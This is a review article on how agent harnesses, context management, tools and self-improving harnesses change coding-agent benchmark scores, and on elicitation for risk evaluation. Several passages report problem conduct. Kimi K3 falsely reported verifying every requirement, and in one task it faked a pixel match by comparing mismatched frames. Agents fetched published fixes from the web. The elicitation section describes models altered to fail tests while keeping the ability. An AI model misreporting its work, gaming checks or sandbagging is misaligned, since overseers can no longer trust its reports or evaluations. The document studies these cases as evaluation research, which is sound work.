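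Four cells with so few reruns can illustrate the method but cannot settle anything. HY4-Preview solved 26 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode on its first runs, then 24 in both on its second. If only its first runs are used, the interaction between model and harness accounts for 98% of the variance. If only its second runs are used, the harness and the interaction each account for almost exactly half.

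Larger experiments show the same dependence on the models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks for personal assistants, such as picking a restaurant from conflicting notes and bookings. The November release reports 53,100 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses, and a December revision extends this to 84,600 attempts by 19 models. In the revision, the five harnesses' averages range from 42.2% to 44.7%. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five, but the spread is too narrow to give OpenClaw a real advantage.

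Averages hide much of what happens to individual models. For the 18 models that ran in every harness, the median range of scores was 47.9 points across models in the same harness and 8.3 points across harnesses for the same model. Among the five best models, those ranges were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Koc and colleagues warn that choosing models by their observed scores narrows the range across models, and that the result is not a general rule for strong models. But many buyers choose only among the strongest models, so the five-model comparison is the relevant one for them.

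In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired five frontier models with four harnesses and tested them on harder work from three benchmarks, including 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a lean harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. They scored only one run per task, so Claude's lead of five in OpenHands could be luck, but the 24-task swing from that lead to a deficit of 19 in PI is too large to be luck.

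The next table applies the variance formula to the published scores from these experiments.

| Experiment and models | Harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Liu and Han, all seven models, hard tasks | 3 | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models (November) | 5 | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues, best four of those | 5 | 15% | 47% | 39% |
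| Li and colleagues, five models, Terminal-Bench 4 | 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra only | 4 | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The model explains nearly all the variance when the models range from weak to strong. When the models are similarly strong, little variance remains, and the harness and its interaction with the model explain most of it. Both camps can therefore be right about their own comparisons. These percentages also don't show how much total variance there is. In Koc and colleagues' results, comparing only the best four models cuts the total by about 94%.

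The interaction column includes rerun noise because the formula has no separate term for it. Noise is a minor part of the column for Koc and colleagues, who base each score on 900 attempts, but could be a larger part for Li and colleagues. The table also suggests a qualification to the thesis, that among strong models, production harnesses differ less in general quality than in which models they suit. Claude Code had the lowest average of the harnesses across the best four models because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon did badly in it, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored above its own average there.

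### Why a harness suits one model and not another

Li and colleagues' logs show some of the reasons results differ between harnesses. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit request that left out the text to be written. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it for sending the same malformed request four times. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

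PI has a different weakness. Its shell sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own time limits. A time limit in the harness therefore matters less for a model that sets its own.

Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. That harness prompts the model to continue when its reply hits the length cap. Across all models, it did so in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero. However, Li and colleagues had assembled this agent themselves from a framework, and on two benchmarks they had it report the remaining time before every request, which may also have helped.

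Sometimes a harness changes only whether the agent meets a formal requirement. In the restaurant task by Koc and colleagues, the agent had to recommend a venue and name the files that supported the choice. It picked the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, and 331 attempts failed solely because it did not name the files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed for this reason in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. The pass rates differ greatly, although a user might have found the recommendations equally useful.

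### Do vendors' own harnesses have an advantage?

A vendor can tune its harness to its model and train the model on that harness, so the two should work well together. Such training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. According to Liu and Han, Thangarajah and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models' scores varied far less.

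Controlled tests of commercial frontier models have not found a general advantage for the vendor's own harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from several vendors. It used private code repositories and recent programming-contest problems to keep the solutions out of the models' training data. Each pairing of model and harness attempted the same 80 tasks twice.

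Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the difference (vendor's harness minus deepagents) run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so Arjmandi rightly does not call the harnesses equal. He also chose the 80 tasks to include every one on which the two vendors' agents disagreed in a trial round, so they are not representative of ordinary work.

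Claude's near-tie overall combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. This contrast is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.003), but Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data and presents the result as a pattern for others to test.

Other experiments give mixed results too:

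- In the November scores from Koc and colleagues, Claude Code was the best of five harnesses for one of three Claude models, and Codex was the best for one of three GPT models.
- Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was Claude Opus 5's best harness on two benchmarks and lost to OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra.
- Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line harness. It solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, within the range of the three general harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 had at most a small lead in Claude Code on the larger set and none on the hard one.
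- *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had models try to improve another agent's harness. When a model worked in its vendor's harness, it achieved the larger gain in 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and in 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

On the July 2026 Terminal-Bench leaderboard, most models scored higher in their developer's harness, but the alternative was the benchmark's plain baseline, not a competing harness. These results show that competing harnesses often do about as well as the developer's own with the same model, though they don't show that tuning by a vendor is useless.

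### Wide spreads and faulty connections

Two experiments found much larger gaps between harnesses. In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues ran six harnesses over the same pool of models, and Liu and Han report that the harnesses' scores spanned 23.8 points. In Claw-SWE-Bench, Zheng and colleagues ran five harnesses on one model, and the scores spanned 27.4 points.

Claw-SWE-Bench also shows that a score can depend heavily on the adapter, the code someone must write to connect a harness to a benchmark. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54.3-point difference comes entirely from the adapter and is twice the spread among all five harnesses. A large gap between harnesses may therefore mean that the testers connected one of them poorly.

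Even careful teams have to make choices of this kind. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, which fails without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. With OpenCode as shipped, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the 45 hard tasks. On the larger set, that model scored about 2 points lower without the program and Qwen3.8-27B scored about 2 points higher, so much of the 11-point drop may be noise. Li and colleagues raised OpenHands's output limit because its default for their connection was only 16,000 tokens. Koc and colleagues left one model out of the Hermes harness because they would have had to modify Hermes to include it.

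Internet access can distort a comparison even more. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials. Among scored trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. They discarded these results and blocked the network, since better web tools could have made a harness appear better at programming.

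Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, points to smaller harness effects. Liu and Han report that its scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, compared with 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Most entries are single runs, so part of the 4.9-point spread is probably random variation between runs.

Starace registered his analysis in advance and directly tested the interaction between harness and model on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. According to Liu and Han, the interaction was statistically significant. Registering the analysis matters because a grid of models and harnesses offers many patterns to pick from afterwards, as with Arjmandi's division of tasks. Together with the work of Li and colleagues and Koc and colleagues, this result makes the interaction better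 established than any general ranking of harnesses.

### Do better models need less from the harness?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on bug-fixing tasks the benefit of an elaborate harness shrinks as models improve. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands scored 13.6 points above the simpler mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points above it with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. Hu, Zhang and colleagues then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

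Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest scored almost the same in OpenCode (34.3%) as in mini-SWE-agent (33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model cannot use a complex harness and a strong one hardly needs it. However, gaps of 2.7 or 0.6 points on 300 tasks are well within rerun noise, so the evidence for this trend comes mainly from the larger gaps between harnesses for weaker models.

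The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3 points from OpenCode on the same tasks, but almost nothing on bug fixes.

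One explanation is that bug fixing has become too easy to reveal a difference. In Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of tasks in every harness, leaving little room for improvement. Another explanation, proposed by Hu and colleagues, is that developers may have trained recent models specifically on tasks like SWE-bench.

Other studies give mixed evidence. Li and colleagues report that Harness-Bench found weaker models more sensitive to the harness, in line with Epoch AI's view. Yet in their own experiment, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 17 of 63 tasks across the four configurable harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied by only four. DeepSeek never solved more than six tasks, however, so its score had little room to vary. Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses will still matter as models improve, noting that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code for better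 models rather than removing them. Those redesigns show what developers find worth building, but they don't measure the gain. On present evidence, harness gains shrink as a benchmark becomes easy for the models and can reappear on harder tasks.

### What a swap does to cost

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate. Liu and Han compared harnesses running the same model on the same tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. With GLM, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

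Three quantities determine how many tokens a run uses: the length of the fixed text that the harness sends with every request, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The harness with the shortest prompt does not always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent, the smallest harness, used the most tokens because it took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and every step sends the history again.

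Spending more per task does not reliably improve an agent's results. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. Liu and Han also cite work by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model. The harness's score did not improve significantly, while its token use nearly doubled.

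The most extreme figure is probably too high. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with both models. The two harnesses took similar numbers of turns, so the difference would have to come from tokens per turn. But Goose's totals work out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, less than the fixed text of even mini-SWE-agent. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's counter probably missed most of that text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

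Arjmandi found an error of this kind in his own work. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. Some software includes this cached text in its count of input tokens, and some reports it separately. Arjmandi's program counted it twice for deepagents, which roughly doubled the input count for deepagents. He withdrew his first estimates, in which deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Claude and 1.8 times as much with GPT.

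His corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Claude ratio remains doubtful because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage records. Depending on which harness incurred their cost, deepagents could have cost 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's own harness.

A difference in token use becomes a difference in pass rate once the token budget is tight enough. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which all three harnesses had solved about 83% of the larger set, and counted as failed any trial that had written more than about 7,900 tokens. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%, widening the gap between harnesses from 0.2 points to nearly 20. They did not rerun the agents under a real limit, and an agent that knew its budget might have worked differently. Still, the 50-step limit that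 Zhang and colleagues used may be part of the reason they found such large effects.

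## Experiments that change one part of the harness

Swapping a whole harness changes its prompts, tools and context management together, so a difference in scores does not show which part caused it. Other experiments change one part and leave the rest alone. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a single harness, keeping its control loop fixed and varying context management, planning and tools across 176 settings. It tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5. Each model attempted every task once per setting, so a difference of a few points may be random variation between runs.

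### Context management

Fan and colleagues' baseline stopped the run when the conversation outgrew the context window. They compared it with four alternatives:

- replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders
- doing the same, but giving the model a tool to recall the originals
- summarising old messages
- using placeholders first, and summaries only if the conversation was still too long

These methods raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window and 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. When the harness summarised old messages, the largest Nemotron model's pass rate rose from 6.4% to 58.4% in the small window and from 59.8% to 65.8% in the large one.

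Most of the gain came from avoiding context overflow. With the small context window, 79% of the baseline runs hit the limit, usually while the model was still looking for the code to change, compared with 9% with the large window. Agents with context management divided their work among the same stages in similar proportions but got further.

The choice among the four methods affected cost more than score. Placeholders followed by summaries had the lowest average cost at every window size. The recall tool had almost no effect. In more than half of the settings that offered it, no model called it, and adding it to placeholders lowered the score by an average of 0.4 points.

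*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested an even smaller window of 20,480 tokens. The control version of the harness kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The treated version began shortening old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more from them as they aged. It also prompted the model to change approach when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands.

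The small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, run with a small context window, solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the control version and 72 in the treated version. The average share of target tests that its patches fixed rose from 28% to 49%. With a 262,144-token window, the two versions solved 102 and 101 tasks, respectively. Three other open-weight models each solved 9 to 31 more tasks with the same treatment in the small window.

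Lewis changed three things together, so the experiment does not show how much the reminders about stalled work contributed. The treated runs also took twice as many turns in total, because the control runs stopped at the limit. Each version ran once per task, and the rise from 43 to 72 is no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that groups tasks by repository. A similar rise on SWE-bench Pro, from 31 to 72 of 316 tasks, remains significant under that test.

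One result does not fit the overflow explanation. On FeatureBench, a third coding benchmark, the treated version still fixed more of the target tests in the large window (30.7% against 23.9%), although both versions fully solved only five of 183 tasks. Lewis ran those two versions at different stages of the harness's development, so this comparison is less well controlled than the others.

A 20,480-token window is very small for current agents. Claude Code's fixed text would fill about four fifths of it. With much larger windows, a harness may rarely need to shorten the context. When Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen on 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, the harness compressed the context in only one. In that run it reduced about 834,000 tokens to 7,800, and the summary still contained the path of the file to deliver, the scores measured so far and the options the model had rejected.

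Strong models can also gain a lot when the context window is small. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models chose what to summarise and when, using an indicator of how full their context was. With a 32,000-token budget, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the OfficeQA Pro v2 benchmark rose from 21% to 56%. Models differed in how they used this ability, and changing the prompt changed when they used it.

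### Tools

The SWE-agent developers think newer models need few special commands, and this holds for some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested. Fan's team compared a full tool set, which included bash, with bash alone. Both setups had a 128,000-token window and kept the planning and recall tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set → bash only | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set → bash only |
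|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The smallest model kept requesting tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such requests. The largest Nemotron model used the shell to do more in each step. The median size of its largest edit per task grew from 18 lines to 54, and it made about a third fewer tool calls on SWE-bench.

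Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the full tool set, but its score fell 23 points when it had only bash. A third of its bash-only runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with about 1% with the full set. On Terminal-Bench, where it already made 72% of its tool calls through bash, it did slightly better with bash alone. A model's score with a full tool set therefore does not reliably predict how well it will do with only a shell.

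The bash-only version also lacked some of the harness's checks. The file tools required the model to read a file before editing it and reported syntax errors after each edit. Some of Mistral's loss may come from the missing checks.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, 2026) tested two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their normal tools, with bash alone, and with a single tool that executes code. The pass rates were statistically tied on both bug fixes and synthetic computing tasks. In three of the four combinations of agent and task type, the single code tool cost less than the cheaper of the other two setups, or about the same.

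*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), which covers 11,700 runs with three models, found a similar result. Tools based on executing code gave similar performance with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token costs. One script can replace several tool calls, so the history is sent to the model fewer times.

Scores differed more on office work. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with chat, shared files and artificial coworkers. Opus scored 44.9% with 60 typed tools (each with a fixed purpose and set arguments), 69.4% with bash alone and 67.2% with both. Bash alone also reduced its token use from 945,000 to 264,000 per task. GPT-5.5's scores followed the same pattern. On APEX-Agents, which covers finance, consulting and law, Opus scored 7.4 points higher with bash alone than with typed tools,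 and GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points higher.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, both versions had bash. Mak and colleagues' typed tools did not include a shell, so their result mostly reflects the benefit of letting a model run any code it writes. For these two models, removing the typed tools made no difference that the experiment could detect, but scores on TheAgentCompany fell by more than 20 points without the shell. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools themselves because the benchmark supplied none, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

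As a compromise, Mak and colleagues also let the model write programs that could call only the typed tools. This raised Opus's score on TheAgentCompany from 44.9% to 52.9% and left GPT-5.5's unchanged. They recommend this setup for companies that must restrict an agent to approved actions, and bash for companies that can isolate the code the agent runs.

### Plans and checks

Planning was the third part Fan and colleagues varied. When it was on, the harness prompted the model to write a plan, gave it a tool for updating the plan, and showed it the current version at every turn. On SWE-bench, planning raised the smallest Nemotron model's pass rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited a file fell from 69% to 28%.

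For the 550-billion-parameter model, planning lowered the pass rate from 67.8% to 65.8%, a difference that chance could explain. But it also cut the model's cost by 30%, because the model spent fewer turns checking its work after an edit, and those extra checks had apparently done little to raise the pass rate.

Li and colleagues compared matched runs in different harnesses. This is weaker evidence than changing one part of a harness, but their logs show what happened after each error, which helps explain which checks are useful. In ten pairs of runs, they examined 192 failure signals, such as error messages and failed tests. The model usually responded by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases.

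A model can respond to a problem only if the harness sends it a signal. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and it ran the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked a quit command. In openJiuwen, the shell returned a timeout after 300 seconds. The model worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. In PI, whose shell has no default time limit, the same mistake left the agent waiting until the 40-minute deadline.

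Self-checks were much less effective. Kimi K3 failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and in every report it wrote that it had verified every requirement.

One of the failed tasks was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The model did not have the reference, so it wrote its own simulation to compare against. It made some real repairs, then removed the last differences by comparing frame 60 of its simulation with frame 40 of the chip's output. The harness then prompted it to check every requirement again. It used the same comparison for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match, but the benchmark's test found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

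openJiuwen sent this request to check again on 54 of the 63 tasks, and it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. A timeout or a failed test gives the model new information. A general request to look again gives it none, so a model with a faulty test is likely to repeat the fault.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reaches a similar result by removing parts from automatically developed harnesses for two small models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, removing a mid-run checkpoint, a check before finishing, or a set of hard blocks made no measurable difference. Removing a file of lessons lowered its score on held-out tasks by 0.076, and removing a ledger and the controls that used it lowered it by 0.145.

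The ledger had no measurable effect without the lessons file. The effect of adding or removing one part can therefore depend on what else is in the harness. Removing the check before finishing cut the 4-billion-parameter model's delivery rate on held-out tasks from 88% to 73%, an exception to the otherwise weak results for checks.

### One harness over 35 releases

Developers change their harnesses often, so comparing releases is another way to test whether the changes help. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. They ran each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

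The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39.0%. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. This is a 71% increase, though Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe it as nearly double.

Token use rose partly because the fixed text at the start of each run grew by about 8% and the model took 18% more turns. The harness resends the fixed text and the growing history at every turn, so the two increases compound.

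Individual updates could have large effects. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the pass rate stayed at 26.0%. The newer version included rewritten search tools and changed how tool output reached the model. The changes had all passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

Pass rates across the 35 releases spanned 16 points. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, and at that rate 35 identical releases would span roughly 10 points by chance. Some releases were therefore probably better than others, but the data are too noisy to tell reliably which ones.

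The lack of progress may also depend on the model and the time limit. Developers may have tuned later releases for newer Qwen models, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every run after ten minutes, which disadvantages releases that take more turns.

### Letting a model rewrite its own harness

Some researchers now automate the whole process of changing a harness, testing it and keeping what works. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model improves the harness around it, starting from a minimal one. Each round has five steps:

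1. The model attempts a set of tasks in the current harness. The system records every message, tool call and test result. It also measures the pass rate on a second set, whose records the model will not see.
2. The system groups the failures from the first set. Two failures belong together only if they match in three ways: why the test rejected the result, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general weakness it revealed. Two timeouts can therefore end up in different groups.
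3. The same model, running in the current harness, receives the main groups of failures, examples of behaviour to preserve and a list of earlier edits. It proposes several different edits, each aimed at one weakness and as small as possible.
4. The system tests each edit on both sets of tasks. It keeps an edit if neither pass rate falls and at least one rises.
5. It merges the accepted edits into the harness and begins again. If no edit passes, the harness stays the same.

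The edits for MiniMax M2.5 added instructions to create required files earlier and to stop unproductive loops sooner. For GLM-5, the edits preserved environment settings between shell commands and moved the agent more quickly from exploring to implementing.

Pass rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Tasks with visible records | Tasks with hidden records |
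|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

The last column probably overstates the gains. *Self-Harness* calls these tasks "held-out", but the system used their pass rates in step 4 to choose which edits to keep. Some edits pass this test by luck. If rerun noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score, an edit with no effect has at least about a one-in-four chance of being kept. The percentages in that column all fit counts out of 42, so MiniMax's 21-point gain would be nine extra successes.

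A stricter experiment also found large gains. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search that improved an open-weight model's harness for legal work. On a test set the search never used, the share of individual criteria the agent met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%. The share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 0% to 5.0%, because missing one criterion fails the task. In *StarHarness*, a similar search raised scores by 20 to 35 points on three enterprise benchmarks and cut inference costs by 17% to 53%.

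A harness built for one model can hurt another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a search produced harnesses for software security work. The one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, less than the 32.2 points Gemma gained from a harness built for it.

*MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested on Terminal-Bench, by 9.8 points on average. The smallest gain was 3.8 points, which is less than one task on the 18-task test set, so it may be noise.

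### Solving more tasks or solving them more often

A higher pass rate can mean that the agent solves tasks it could never solve before, or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first expansion and the second elicitation, and separates them by giving the agent many attempts at each task.

Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k is the expected share solved at least once in k attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

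`1 − (1 − p)^k`

Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks 30% of the time in the old harness. In the new harness, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

- Pass@1 is 30% for the old harness and (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45% for the new one.
- Pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, for the old harness. For the new one it is about 50%, because five attempts almost guarantee the first task and still never solve the second.

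The new harness is better if you get only one attempt, but the old one is better if you can make five attempts and recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a test. The old one is also better for collecting examples of successful work to train on.

Kim and colleagues used an automatic search to improve harnesses, then ran the old and new versions up to 128 times per task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points but its pass@64 by only 3. The model solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once with the old harness, and 49 of those plus seven others with the new one. Most of the gain therefore came from eliciting abilities the model already had, and the net increase of three tasks could easily be chance.

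The comparison with a larger model changes in the same way. With one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B in its new harness beat GPT-OSS-120B in the old one by 16 points. The larger model had caught up by 11 attempts and led by 60% to 56% after 64.

Kim and colleagues also found a clear case of expansion. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the old harness, the second search repeated the question, so the model never found the article on the producer in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name from the first search. The model then found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. More attempts in the old harness would probably not have helped, because the model still wouldn't have received the information it needed.

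The new harnesses only slightly increased the share of the hardest HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B could solve. After 128 attempts, it had solved 70.7% of them at least once in the old harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the two new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% in the old harness. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, the new harnesses raised the share solved at least once from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a harness has more room to help when it can change what the agent observes, as in a search or an app, than when all the information is already in the prompt.

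Neither Fan and colleagues nor Lewis gave agents repeated attempts, so their results do not settle the question for context management. Expansion seems likely in cases of overflow, because if a task needs more reading than the context window can hold, running it again with the same window will rarely help.

### Models trained inside one harness

The experiments above all keep the weights fixed, but training can fit those weights to a particular harness. This may be why Fan and colleagues' smallest model kept calling tools that were not available.

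*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers an explanation based on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page tasks. It divides an agent's performance into a ceiling, which is the best result any model could achieve through a given harness, and a mismatch, which is how far the model's choices fall short of that ceiling. Training in a fixed harness can reduce only the mismatch, while changing the harness can alter both.

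In one experiment, a new harness let the model send several clicks at once. This slightly raised the highest score the model could reach, but the loss from the mismatch between the model and the harness grew by about ten times as much, so the score fell. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than it had in the old one. Testing a new harness only with existing weights can therefore make a useful design look bad. Changing how the harness presented a page could also make a trained model fail most tasks, even though the best action at every step stayed the same.

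The benefit of training also varies with the harness. *Polar* (2026) is a system that trains models inside existing harnesses using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Li and colleagues report that it improved the same model by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have been well adapted to Qwen Code, leaving little to gain there. If so, the larger gain reflects how poorly the model suited Codex at the start as much as how well the training worked.

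Training in several harnesses can reduce this dependence. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained across a planned set of harness variations did better in unfamiliar external harnesses than models trained in one complex harness. Training in a minimal harness does not give the same protection. Li and colleagues cite work by Kyungmin Kim and colleagues in which agents trained this way got much worse when their tools changed.

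## What evaluators find when they look for the most a model can do

People who evaluate models for risk want to know the most that anyone could get out of a model. A leaderboard that runs every model in the same mediocre harness may still rank them roughly correctly, but in that harness a model that could help someone break into a network may fail a risk evaluator's test and look safe. The largest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' study, for example, would have seemed nearly helpless to anyone who tested it only in a small context window without context management.

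Evaluators call the search for this upper end elicitation. It covers everything they do after training to bring out what a model can do, such as writing better prompts, adding tools and raising budgets. (Kim and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for solving the same tasks more reliably.)

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten governments and their testing bodies discuss the choice between comparing models fairly and finding the most each can do. They say evaluators should always score answers the same way. How far evaluators should also standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

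METR (2024), an early set of guidelines from an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gave the security reasons for trying to elicit the most a model can do. If someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, others can modify the model. Even if the weights stay secure, a large user base will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. A developer could also have altered the model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to hide.

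### Elicitation protocols

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, summarises its checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline so they can tell how much a new prompt or harness adds. They then choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might raise the score. They report what didn't help as well as what did, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats some of the checklist as norms that will change.

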